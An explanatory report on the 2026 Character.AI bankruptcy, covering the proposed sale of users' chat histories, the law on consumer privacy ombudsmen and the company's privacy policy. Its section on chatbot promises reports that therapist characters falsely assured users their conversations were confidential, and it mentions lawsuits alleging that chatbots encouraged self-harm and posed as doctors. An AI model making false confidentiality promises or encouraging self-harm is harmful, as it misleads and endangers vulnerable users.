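# The Privacy Ombudsman in the Character.AI Bankruptcy

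## Character.AI and its bankruptcy

In November 2026 a federal bankruptcy court in Delaware ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman in the case of Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI. A consumer privacy ombudsman is an independent person who advises a bankruptcy court on how a sale of personal data would affect consumers. The company had filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and was selling its assets, including its users' accounts and their stored conversations with chatbots. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, and a bipartisan coalition of states had requested the appointment. According to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026), the ombudsman is to review any proposed sale of users' accounts, chat data or other sensitive details about them, and any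 sale that covers the company's AI technology or the running of the platform. As of 6 December, the auction was over and the company had picked its winning bidders, but the judge had not yet approved a sale. The approval hearing was due to start the next day.

### What people use the platform for

Character.AI lets people create "characters", chatbots with their own personalities, and publish them for other users to talk to. The U.S. Trustee told the court that the platform has 12 million monthly active users worldwide, who typically spend two hours a day on it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

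Much of what users discussed with the chatbots was personal. Young users treated them as friends, therapists, confidants and even sexual and romantic partners, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) adds physicians to these roles and says users reportedly raised subjects including self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

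Most companies that go bankrupt hold customer records, typically names, addresses and purchases. A stranger can guess at somebody's troubles from a purchase history, but users talking to a chatbot that plays a therapist describe their troubles outright, often believing that nobody else will read what they write. The conversations are also hard to treat as anonymous because, according to Giella, they are linked to user profiles and to metadata such as IP addresses, possibly other location data, and "risk scores" that the company gave to users it had flagged. "Chat data" here means the stored conversations plus the linked account details and metadata.

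The states say the proposed sale includes chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts. That is well above the 12 million monthly users, presumably because it includes people who stopped using the service without deleting their accounts. More than 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, describes these as accounts "declared under 18", so the count excludes minors who claimed to be adults.

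### From startup to defendant

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google AI researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021. Two years later it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. In August 2024 both founders returned to Google under a $2.7 billion licensing deal, and the company's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Within days he faced about 100 employees who wanted to know what would happen to the business, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

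Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown that Dupré describes as closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged the suicide. Other families also sued over self-harm and suicide. In early 2026 Character.AI settled several of these cases, and Google joined the settlement with Setzer's mother.

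The settlements did not resolve the governments' claims. Kentucky has sued, alleging that the chatbots encouraged users to cut, starve or kill themselves, and Pennsylvania has sued over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas as defendants alongside the company. The current chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*.

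In 2025, under this pressure, the company stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It called the measures "extraordinary steps for our company" and more conservative than those of its competitors. Because the change did not empty the archive, the states could still count millions of minors' accounts in the autumn of 2026.

### Why the company filed

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said its board had chosen a court-supervised sale after reviewing the alternatives. Adams's sworn declaration was more specific, citing high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable, and potential investors' worries about litigation.

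The figures in that declaration suggest that the company would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes them from reporting by the news site 404 Media. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and about $7 million a month from January to August 2026, for a total of $56.1 million in those eight months. Its revenue from all sources, including advertising, never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Even after deep cuts, computing alone cost more than the company earned in its best month, and salaries and benefits added another $19.7 million over the same eight months. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

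Character.AI had tried to cut costs and raise revenue. It moved its chatbots to cheaper chips and adapted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, instead of developing its own. It cut staff, introduced advertising in mid-2025 and started selling in-app purchases in early 2026. Many employees left anyway because they doubted that the company would last. The company went bankrupt despite growing demand for such products. AI companion apps took in $150 million of mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

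The lawsuits probably hurt Character.AI most by making its losses harder to finance. A company that loses money every month depends on new investment, and Adams told the court that litigation had made investors wary. Koebler reads the filings as an admission that the business was unsustainable with or without the lawsuits, which seems right as far as the operating losses go.

The losses also help explain why the company planned to go from filing to auction in about seven weeks. At August's rate, two more months of operation would use up most of the $20 million that Disney had offered for a licence to some of the technology. The company warned that it would shut the platform down if nobody made a workable offer to keep it running.

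### How a Chapter 11 sale works

Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. The bankrupt company is called the debtor, and the people and businesses it owes money to are its creditors. Character Technologies put more than 200 parties on its creditor list and estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each.

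In most Chapter 11 cases the existing managers stay in charge, but they must look after the creditors' interests and need the judge's permission for anything outside the ordinary course of business, such as selling the company. The U.S. Trustee oversees the process. This office can object to what the company proposes, and it selects the ombudsman if the court orders an appointment. Despite its title, it does not take over the company or hold its property. In late October, 39 states and the District of Columbia joined the U.S. Trustee's objection, as Rijo (2026) reported in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*.

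A section 363 sale, named for a section of the Bankruptcy Code, is a court-approved sale of a bankrupt company's assets, usually after an auction. The company first looks for a stalking horse bidder, whose signed offer sets the minimum that others must beat. This protects the company from an auction with only low bids. The court then approves bidding rules and deadlines, rival bidders submit their offers, and the company holds the auction and picks a winner. Creditors, governments and other affected parties can object, and the judge hears their objections at a sale hearing before deciding whether to approve the sale and on what conditions. The auction result isn't binding until the judge approves the sale, which judges generally do if the company has a sound business reason for it and has run a fair process.

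Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the stalking horse bidder for the consumer platform, signed a $10 million offer in mid-November, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The company won the auction about two weeks later with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration.

The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice that describes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". In such a sale, the buyer takes the assets without the debts and claims attached to them, and creditors seek payment from the sale proceeds. Buyers pay more for this certainty because they might otherwise take on a troubled business's debts and lawsuits. But it raises the question of whether the buyer must keep the company's promises about users' data. The states say that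 under the proposed terms the buyer would not have to honour a user's deletion request.

### Why the best price can work against users

A company in Chapter 11 has to seek the best price for its assets because its creditors bear the loss if it sells for less. The two winning bids, for the platform and for Disney's licence, total a little over $52 million, while liabilities may be almost twice that, so a difference of a few million dollars matters to the creditors.

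The company owes most users no money, so most have no claim on the proceeds of the sale. They stand to lose control over what they once said, and nobody at the auction is bidding to protect that control. Protecting it can also lower the price, because a buyer who must ask each user for consent, delete old conversations or refrain from training AI models on them can do less with the archive.

That archive may be valuable on its own. *The New Distressed Asset*, by lawyers at Spencer Fane, describes specialised funds and other buyers that now seek the training data of failing AI companies, a market it says did not exist five years ago. It warns that a company which fails to value its data properly "risks leaving substantial value on the table". The advice concerns AI bankruptcies in general, but it shows that a manager who tries to do right by the creditors has a reason to sell the data with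 as few restrictions as the law allows.

Character Technologies rejects that description of the sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that the buyer would continue to run the platform, that user information would transfer so people could keep their characters and chat histories, and that the buyer would not receive under-18 accounts or their data. This response has some merit, because users want different things. A person who talks to the same character every night may dread a shutdown more than a change of owner, but the same sale can harm someone who confided in a chatbot at a bad time, then left, and may now want everything erased.

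The company may accept "higher or otherwise better offers", so a lower bid with stronger terms could win. The judge needs to know what a bid's terms would mean for users, but the seller and the bidders have little reason to volunteer bad news. Federal law provides for an ombudsman to give the judge this information in some data sales.

### Timeline of the case

Where a line names no source, the date comes from *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. All dates are in 2026.

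- 12 October: Character Technologies files for Chapter 11 in Delaware, as case number 26-11603.
- 13 October: Disney and the company enter into a stalking horse agreement for the technology licence.
- 14 October: 40 attorneys general step into the case over users' privacy, as Rijo reports.
- 27 October: the U.S. Trustee asks the court for a consumer privacy ombudsman, according to Smalley.
- 29 October: Rijo reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia have joined the U.S. Trustee's objection.
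- 30 October: the judge encourages the company to consider an ombudsman but does not require one, according to the news service MLex, which *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) cites.
- 4 November: the court approves the bidding rules.
- 11 November: the states object to the Disney licence, according to Giella.
- 14 November: the company names Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse bidder for the consumer platform, according to Dupré.
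- 18 November: Oregon's attorney general announces that the court has ordered an ombudsman and that the U.S. Trustee has chosen one, as Nguyen reports.
- 24 November: the deadline for bids passes.
- By 27 November: the judge approves Smirks and Pangs as stalking horse bidder on condition that the company reveal who is behind it, according to Dupré.
- 2 December: the company announces the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.
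- 7 and 8 December: new dates for the sale hearing, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The court had first planned it for 3 and 4 December.
- About 31 December: the company expects to complete the sales, if the judge approves them, according to its announcement of 2 December.

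## When the law requires a privacy ombudsman

US law requires an ombudsman for a bankrupt company's sale of personal data only if the company told customers that it wouldn't pass their details to outsiders and the sale would break that promise. The sensitivity of the data makes no difference. Bankruptcy law requires an ombudsman before a shoe shop can sell a mailing list it promised never to share, but not before a dating app that made no such promise can sell its members' profiles.

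Section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code restricts the sale, section 101(41A) defines the data that the restriction covers, and section 332 sets out the ombudsman's job.

### Why Congress wrote the rules

Congress added all three provisions in the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act of 2005. It was responding mainly to Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that tried to sell families' details after promising never to share them. The American Bankruptcy Institute, a professional association, also links the provisions to Living.com, a bankrupt retailer that settled with the Texas attorney general.

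Senators Patrick Leahy and Orrin Hatch sponsored the amendment. Leahy complained that failed firms could auction their customer databases "without any privacy considerations". He told the Senate that once a company had promised to keep children's information confidential, "it will be". In *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts*, an empirical study of ombudsmen's work, Bradley (2023) argues that Leahy oversold the law, and the statute's wording supports this.

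Bankruptcy weakens the ordinary reasons for keeping privacy promises. A healthy company that sells its customers' secrets may lose those customers and face a fine, but a company about to close has no customers to keep, and a fine mostly reduces what its creditors receive. Failing companies also tend to lose their IT staff and the people who remember what the company promised. Some ombudsmen have treated this as a reason to sell the data, since a solvent buyer can look after it better than a seller with no money. Bradley points out that deleting the data would protect people better still, but that ombudsmen seldom propose it.

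Customers are also unlikely to defend themselves in court, since each has too little at stake to hire a lawyer. According to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, Congress wanted a privacy expert in the process so that someone would raise customers' interests.

### The test in section 363(b)(1)

The restriction in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* applies only if the company's privacy policy meets two conditions. The company must have disclosed the policy to an individual while offering a product or service, and the policy must prohibit the transfer of personally identifiable information to anyone "not affiliated with the debtor". The policy must also have been in effect on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. Otherwise, this provision restricts the sale of the customer database no more than the sale of other property, such as office furniture.

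"Affiliated" here roughly means that one company holds at least 20% of the other's voting shares, so an outside bidder at an auction will rarely qualify. The Code applies the restriction to "the trustee", which in most Chapter 11 cases means the bankrupt company itself, not the U.S. Trustee.

If both facts are present, the company can still sell the data if it shows that the sale is consistent with the policy. Otherwise, it can ask the judge to approve the sale, which the judge can do only after the appointment of an ombudsman, notice and a hearing. The judge must give "due consideration to the facts, circumstances, and conditions" of the sale and find "that no showing was made" that it would violate other applicable law, such as a state privacy statute or the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

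A company that promised never to sell its customers' data may still sell it with a judge's approval, because the promise only makes the procedure more careful.

The wording about other law also favours the seller, because the judge need only find that nobody has shown the sale to be unlawful. Bradley thinks this puts the burden on objectors, and cites an ombudsman who apparently thought the judge need consider the point only "when the issue has been raised by a party". A judge would probably pay attention if an ombudsman called a sale illegal, but it clearly matters who turns up. In the Character.AI case, 42 attorneys general turned up, and they have the lawyers and the motive to show that a sale is unlawful.

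A company may be able to avoid an ombudsman by changing its privacy policy shortly before it files for bankruptcy. If it collects data for five years under a promise never to sell it, then deletes the promise a week before filing, no prohibition is in effect on the filing date. On a strict reading, the Code then does not require an ombudsman. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has alleged in several cases that such changes are themselves unfair or deceptive. Some ombudsmen have also read "in effect" to include the policy under which the company originally collected the data. The ombudsman in General Motors's 2009 bankruptcy did so because the company had added its clause permitting transfers only the month before. Bradley thinks this is the minority view, but it seems fairer, since customers can only have relied on the policy that existed when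 they handed over their details.

### Whether a conversation counts as personal information

Personally identifiable information has a narrower meaning in the Code than in everyday speech. Section 101(41A) of the U.S. Code lists six basic items:

- a person's name;
- their home address;
- their email or other electronic address;
- their home telephone number;
- their Social Security number;
- their credit card number.

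These count if the person gave them to the company while obtaining a product or service mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The definition doesn't mention payment, so signing up for a free chatbot account should qualify.

Some other information counts only in connection with one of those six items. This includes birth dates, birthplaces, and "any other information concerning an identified individual" that, if disclosed, will result in someone contacting or identifying that individual.

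A user might tell a chatbot that they have started drinking again. If the company stores the message under a random number, with no name or email address, the message is not personally identifiable information under the Code, however private it is, because it contains none of the six items and is not connected to any of them.

The answer changes if the user also types their own name, because the name counts and the rest of the message is now connected to it. A friend's name probably doesn't have the same effect, because the six items must belong to the person who supplied them. The definition may therefore barely cover what a user tells a chatbot about somebody else's affair or illness.

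A conversation stored with an account that carries the user's email address has the necessary connection, but its disclosure must also lead to someone being contacted or identified. On a narrow reading, the message about drinking doesn't meet that requirement, because a stranger who saw only those words wouldn't know who wrote them. A broader reading would count the message, because disclosing it together with the account identifies the writer. The broad reading seems better, since the provision is about information "concerning an identified individual" and the account has already identified the person. A seller could still argue for the narrow reading, which would protect the email address but not the message.

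In many sales, this argument won't affect whether the judge needs an ombudsman. A buyer who wants to keep a platform running needs its accounts, and the email addresses in them are enough to bring the sale within the definition. The argument matters much more if the seller removes the names and addresses and sells only the text, for example to a company that wants to train an AI model on it. On its face, that sale falls outside the restriction.

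People can still be identified after their names are removed. The definition omits usernames, IP addresses, location data and browsing records, and Bradley notes that all of these can identify individuals. Bradley also cites research by Latanya Sweeney showing that a zip code, gender and date of birth, the kind of facts people often mention in conversation, were probably enough to identify 87% of Americans.

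Another gap is that the six items count only if the individual gave them to the company that is now bankrupt. Data that the company bought from a broker or in an earlier bankruptcy sale is not covered. If the buyer of a failed chatbot platform later fails too, users who left before the first sale might have less protection in the second bankruptcy than in the first.

### What the ombudsman does

When a data sale needs a hearing under section 363(b)(1)(B), the judge must order the U.S. Trustee to appoint one "disinterested person" as ombudsman, according to the text of section 332 on the legal reference site FindLaw. The Trustee must make the appointment at least seven days before the hearing begins and cannot serve as the ombudsman.

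Under the Code, a disinterested person is not a creditor, shareholder or insider of the company, and was not a director, officer or employee in the two years before the filing. The person also cannot have an interest materially adverse to the bankrupt estate, its creditors or its shareholders. These general bankruptcy rules about conflicts of interest don't require the ombudsman to know anything about privacy or to be independent of the data industry. In practice, the U.S. Trustees draw on a small group of specialists. According to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, about 33 people have served as ombudsman, and the seven busiest, all lawyers, handled about two-thirds of the cases.

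The seven-day minimum, which dates from a 2009 amendment noted in the U.S. Code, is very short. An ombudsman who starts a week before the hearing has only that week to read the company's policies, find out what data it holds, work out what the buyer plans to do with it and advise the judge. In the Character.AI case, Nguyen reported the appointment 19 days before the rescheduled hearing, which is longer but still little time for a case involving millions of accounts.

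The ombudsman must give the judge information to help with the decision, and may speak at the hearing. Section 332 lists four subjects that this information may cover:

- the company's privacy policy;
- the privacy that consumers might lose or gain if the judge approves the sale;
- the costs or benefits that approval might bring them;
- alternatives that would reduce the losses of privacy or the costs to consumers.

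The alternatives matter most in practice, because they let the ombudsman propose conditions on the sale, such as asking users for consent or leaving some accounts out. The list is not exhaustive, so the ombudsman can raise other matters. It omits the effect of those conditions on the price, which the ombudsman has no duty to consider. The omission is probably sensible, because the seller, the bidders and the creditors can tell the judge if a condition would ruin the deal.

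Ombudsmen may see the data that customers are worried about, so the law forbids them to disclose any personally identifiable information they obtain through their work.

The bankruptcy estate pays the ombudsman, so the creditors bear the cost. Under section 330 of the Bankruptcy Code, the court may award an ombudsman reasonable compensation for necessary services, plus expenses, and may award less than requested. Bradley's figures for cases from 2005 to mid-2020 show a median fee of $13,876 and a median of about 30 hours' work. The most expensive ombudsman in the data cost just over $305,000, which would be about 1% of the winning bid for Character.AI's consumer platform. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* suggests that ombudsmen who hope for further appointments have a reason to keep their fees low, which discourages long investigations.

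An ombudsman advises the judge but can't block a sale or rewrite its terms. The judge decides which recommendations become conditions of the sale, although the company can also accept them voluntarily. Judges usually defer to the ombudsman, according to the same note, so a recommendation carries more weight than the statute gives it. After the sale, an ombudsman has no power to check whether the buyer keeps its commitments or to punish it for breaking them, so enforcement falls to regulators. When Oregon's Justice Department announced the Character.AI appointment, Nguyen used the term "independent watchdog", which suggests a stronger role than section 332 provides.

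### Three invented policies

Suppose an app for keeping private journals goes bankrupt and wants to sell its accounts, including users' email addresses, to an unaffiliated buyer in a section 363 sale. The table applies the test to three policies the app might have had, each of which had been on its website for years and was still there on the filing date.

| The app's policy | Does it prohibit transfers to outsiders? | Is the sale consistent with it? | Does the Code require an ombudsman? |
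|---|---|---|---|
| "We will never sell or share your personal information." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "We will not sell your personal information, except to a buyer of our business." | Yes, with an exception | Yes | No |
| Nothing about sales or transfers | No | Not relevant | No |

If the app made the absolute promise, the judge can approve the sale only after an ombudsman is appointed and a hearing is held. If its policy included the exception, the policy allows this sale even though it prohibits most other transfers. If the app said nothing, the sale breaks no prohibition. Users whose journals are for sale face the same risk in all three cases, but only those who received the strongest promise are guaranteed an ombudsman. This is an odd way to protect privacy, but it follows from Congress's decision to enforce companies' promises instead of setting a general standard for data sales.

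Small changes in the privacy policy's wording can determine whether a sale requires an ombudsman. If the exception covers only "a buyer who agrees to follow this policy" and the winning bidder refuses, the sale is inconsistent with the policy and requires an ombudsman. An exception for a "merger" might not cover the sale of a database alone.

### How companies avoid an ombudsman

The exception for business transfers is now common. Bradley cites a 2015 *New York Times* review of 99 websites, 85 of which had terms allowing them to transfer users' information in a merger, bankruptcy, asset sale or similar deal. Companies had learned to avoid the promises covered by the 2005 Act before Congress passed it. Amazon revised its policy years earlier, within two weeks of a ruling in the Toysmart case.

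Bradley calls the result "privacy theater", meaning that it reassures the public but does little to protect it. The retailer Sports Authority, for example, obtained a sale order stating that it didn't need an ombudsman because the sale complied with its privacy policy. A search of bankruptcy records for the same language produced 80 results, which suggests that lawyers now copy it from case to case. Some companies also hire a privacy expert, sometimes a former ombudsman, to file a report along with the request for a sale. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* objects that the seller's expert is hired to convince the court that there is nothing to worry about.

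A company can also avoid the requirement by structuring the sale differently. Section 363(b)(1) doesn't apply to sales in the ordinary course of business or under a reorganisation plan, which creditors vote on towards the end of many Chapter 11 cases. Bradley found no case in which an ombudsman had reviewed a sale under a plan. A judge can still refuse to confirm an unlawful plan, but somebody has to notice the problem and object.

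Even when the law requires an ombudsman, somebody usually has to raise the issue. In the Delaware bankruptcy court, where Character Technologies filed, a local rule requires a company's sale request to ask for an ombudsman "if necessary". As Bradley observes, this leaves a lot to the discretion of the company, which has a strong incentive to decide that an ombudsman isn't necessary.

It is hard to say how often companies avoid an ombudsman. Bradley's data include 141 cases from 2005 to mid-2020 in which an ombudsman filed a written report on a sale of consumer data. Businesses filed thousands of Chapter 11 cases a year for most of that period, but nobody has counted how many involved selling such data.

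The main reply to this criticism is that the statute sets only a minimum. A judge may appoint an ombudsman even if the sale complies with the company's privacy policy, as happened in the 2022 bankruptcy of Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender with data on about 600,000 customers. The U.S. Trustee asked for an ombudsman, and Celsius answered that its policy allowed the sale. The judge appointed one anyway, reasoning that "a neutral third party would be helpful" given the amount of data. Bradley also found a significant number of cases in which ombudsmen reported on sales even though the company's policy arguably allowed the sale or the company had no disclosed policy.

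A company can also consent to the appointment of an ombudsman, and it may well want to. Bankruptcy lawyers can charge more than $1,000 an hour, so two or three days of arguing over what a privacy policy means could cost more than the median ombudsman's fee. Consent also spares the judge from deciding whether the policy prohibits the sale.

This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it works best for cases that already have wide attention. Celsius had leaked customers' transaction histories, and somebody had turned them into a searchable database before the judge ruled. A small company with an equally sensitive archive might sell it without the U.S. Trustee noticing. Bradley believes ombudsmen appear in only a small minority of the sales that don't clearly break a privacy policy.

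The critics disagree about the remedy. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* would strengthen the ombudsman's role by having U.S. Trustees seek an appointment by default whenever consumer data is for sale and by letting ombudsmen audit buyers afterwards. Bradley is less committed to keeping the office and suggests that the U.S. Trustee's own lawyers could do the ombudsman's work. Bradley would also require the seller to prove the sale is legal and explain why it thinks it doesn't need an ombudsman.

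Requiring an explanation would be most useful when a policy is unclear, because the statutory test then has no quick answer. The U.S. Trustee called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" in the October filing that Smalley reported.

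## What Character.AI told users about their conversations

Character.AI's privacy policy allowed the company to "disclose certain information" if it sold the business, but chatbots on the platform promised users that their conversations would stay private. The company relies on the policy, while the U.S. Trustee and the states have cited the chatbots' promises to the judge.

### The clause on selling the business

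The disputed clause is one sentence under the heading "Business Transfers". Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed* (2026) quotes it from the Trustee's October filing. Under it, the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with the "negotiations or closing" of a merger, financing, sale of assets, or acquisition of all or part of the business. The clause does not require the company to warn users first, ask for their consent, or choose a buyer that will follow the same policy.

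The Trustee took this wording from the 1 July 2026 version of the policy. The Trustee wrote that the company had updated the policy "while the Debtor was apparently actively seeking to sell its assets". The timing looks suspicious because a company can sometimes avoid an ombudsman by dropping a promise shortly before it files for bankruptcy.

But the sale clause predates July. *Business Transfer Data Disclosure*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the same sentence in place on 8 May 2026. The version dated 27 August 2025 also let the company "disclose certain information" in a sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, which relies on a copy the Internet Archive saved in June 2026.

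The changes made in July are harder to identify. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy* (2026) counts one added, three deleted and six modified sentences on 1 July, in a 308-sentence document. Most of the changes ConductAtlas could identify were interface text about subscriptions, advertising breaks and a feature called Lorebook. It logged two more modified sentences on 2 July and twelve more additions and modifications on 3 July, but did not show the wording publicly. Some of these edits could matter even if the sale clause stayed the same, for example if they narrowed users' deletion rights. Checking this would require the full texts, and the Trustee has asked the company to put the earlier versions on the record.

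### Training AI models on chats

The policy also allowed the company to use people's data "to train our artificial intelligence/machine learning models" (ConductAtlas). In a separate training disclosure, the company acknowledges that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

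Only users in the UK and the European Economic Area could opt out of having their conversations used for training. BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, citing the company's page as of June 2026, adds that the opt-out covered only new content, so earlier conversations could still be used. Terms.Law (2026), in an automated review of the July policy, found no general opt-out. It also found that users aged 13 to 17 were treated the same as adults unless regional law gave them more protection.

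### What the chatbots promised

The main evidence of the chatbots' promises is a test by two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, which Hengesbach and Winters describe in *No license required* (2026). A tester discussed mental health with five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters and asked each one, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five said the conversation was confidential. One therapist character replied, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." Another replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise."

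The second of those characters made no exceptions. The other four allowed sharing with the user's consent, and the psychiatrist also made an exception for a risk of harm, as a human psychiatrist would. But the sale contract signed in November requires a court order that lets chats move to the buyer "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", as Rijo reports.

The U.S. Trustee quoted both replies in the October filing, citing the states' notice to the court. Smalley reported the first as what "the Character chatbot" tells users who ask about privacy. That wording makes the evidence sound broader than it is. The test covered five of the platform's many characters, all playing mental health professionals, so it does not show how other kinds of characters would have answered. Still, the therapist characters' answers matter most because users are most likely to confide in them.

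An earlier test had a similar result. Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025), which 22 organisations signed, describes a therapist character with more than 46 million interactions. The character told the tester that anything they shared was confidential unless a subpoena or other legal process required disclosure. The groups sent the complaint to the FTC and every state's attorney general in June 2025, so the company presumably knew about the problem more than a year before it filed for bankruptcy.

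Winters, who directs the federation's work on AI and privacy, wrote to the judge in November 2026 that the chatbots had "encouraged users to share personal sensitive information" by assuring them of privacy. The letter did not ask for any particular order, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026).

The table lists these and other assurances alongside the rights the company reserved in both the August 2025 and July 2026 versions of the policy.

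| Subject | Assurance | Reservation in the policy | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing conversations | Five characters promised confidentiality, in a test published in January 2026 | The company "may disclose certain information" in a sale | Hengesbach and Winters; ConductAtlas |
| Sensitive subjects | One of those characters told the tester to "feel free to share openly" | "[P]lease do not include any sensitive personal information" | Hengesbach and Winters; ConductAtlas |
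| Advertising | The company told the court in October 2026 that it does not share chat content for advertising | It may disclose "personal information to advertising and analytics providers" | *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*; ConductAtlas |
| Deletion | Users can delete their accounts | The company may keep a user's character active if other people could use it | Terms.Law; ConductAtlas |

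The assurance about advertising covers only the sharing of chats with other companies, not Character.AI's own use of them to choose which advertisements a person sees.

### Whether a chatbot's promise is a policy

If a therapist character's promise counts as a policy disclosed to the user, selling that user's chats would seem to violate that policy, and the Bankruptcy Code's restriction would apply.

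There is a reasonable case that the promise counts as a policy. The Code does not require a policy to be a formal document. The company ran the model that wrote the promise, and a user received it on the company's service after asking a direct question. The company also can't easily blame the people who create characters. As the Consumer Federation of America points out, they supply little more than a name, a description and a greeting, and they don't control the underlying model.

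The case against treating a chatbot's replies as policies seems stronger. A policy is normally a rule a company adopts for all its customers, whereas a chatbot composes each answer afresh and may answer the next person differently. If a bank clerk wrongly tells a customer that the bank never shares account details, the clerk has misled the customer but has not changed the bank's policy. Treating each reply as a policy would also be unworkable, since someone would have to search millions of conversations to find out who was promised what. And the policy must be in effect on the filing date, which is an odd requirement to apply to a remark in a chat.

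The company could also point to its warnings. A line below the text box tells users that the character is not a real person and that they should "[t]reat everything it says as fiction". Therapist characters also carry a notice that they are not licensed professionals, but the notice disappears once the user starts messaging. These warnings are of limited help to the company, because a person who asks whether a chat is private wants to know what will really happen to their words, and nothing in the reply indicates that it is fiction. Hengesbach and Winters call the combination "at best confusing".

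A judge would therefore probably not treat the replies as a privacy policy, but could still consider them as evidence that the company misled users. The federation makes that argument in its complaint, which lists false claims of patient confidentiality among the possible violations of law. The replies also matter because the U.S. Trustee wanted an ombudsman particularly for "any information users would reasonably expect to be private", and a user whose therapist character has promised secrecy has good reason to expect privacy.

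### Two readings of the sale clause

The company argued in its reply to the Trustee that the policy in force on the filing date permits the sale, so the law does not require an ombudsman, but said it would consent to one "under appropriate circumstances". The Trustee called the clause ambiguous because it mentions only that the company may "disclose" personal information, "not transfer or sell" it.

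The Trustee's distinction has some basis in ordinary English. A company that lets a bidder inspect its customer records during negotiations has disclosed them but still owns them. The phrase "certain information" is also vague, and nothing in the clause identifies chats as part of it. The advertising clause, by contrast, refers to "personal information". Character.AI could easily have used the wording of OpenAI's equivalent clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces and which allows OpenAI to "share or transfer personal information" in a sale.

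Other parts of the text favour the company. The clause is headed "Business Transfers" and covers the "closing" of a deal as well as the negotiations. By closing, a buyer expects to receive the assets, not just inspect them. "Disclose" is also the policy's general word for passing data to anybody. ToS;DR's *This service gives your personal data to third parties* quotes the opening of the section, which says the company may disclose information "in any of the following circumstances", and the list includes vendors and affiliated companies. If vendors can receive and store people's data under this wording, it is hard to see why a buyer could only look at it. The company can also rely on its terms of service. According to Hengesbach and Winters, its published documents claim a right to "commercialize and otherwise use" everything users submit to the chatbots.

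The company's reading is probably better, and the statutory test also favors it because an unclear permission is not a prohibition. The Trustee would need to argue that the company may disclose information only in the listed circumstances, and that chats fall outside "certain information". Both arguments are possible, but the second would be difficult because the policy treats chats as ordinary data that the company collects.

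Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticizes the sale but told Smalley that the clause reserved the company's right to disclose user data in a sale, whatever users expected. Saubestre objects that people accept such policies long before anyone considers a sale, and argues that the seller should have to ask them to opt in.

An ambiguous privacy policy can affect a sale even if no court rules on what it means. When the bankrupt dating site True.com tried to sell a database of 43 million subscribers, the Texas attorney general objected that its policy "contains ambiguities" about customers' right to consent. The buyer, the rival site PlentyOfFish, cited the attorney general's concerns when it withdrew its offer, according to Inside Privacy's *Texas AG Objections to Transfer of Personal Data*.

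### Conversations from before August 2025

The company's argument concerns the policy in force on the filing date, but many users wrote their messages under earlier versions. The U.S. Trustee asked the company to show whether each version had disclosed that personal data might be transferred in a sale or reorganisation, how the company told users about changes, and whether it gave them enough notice.

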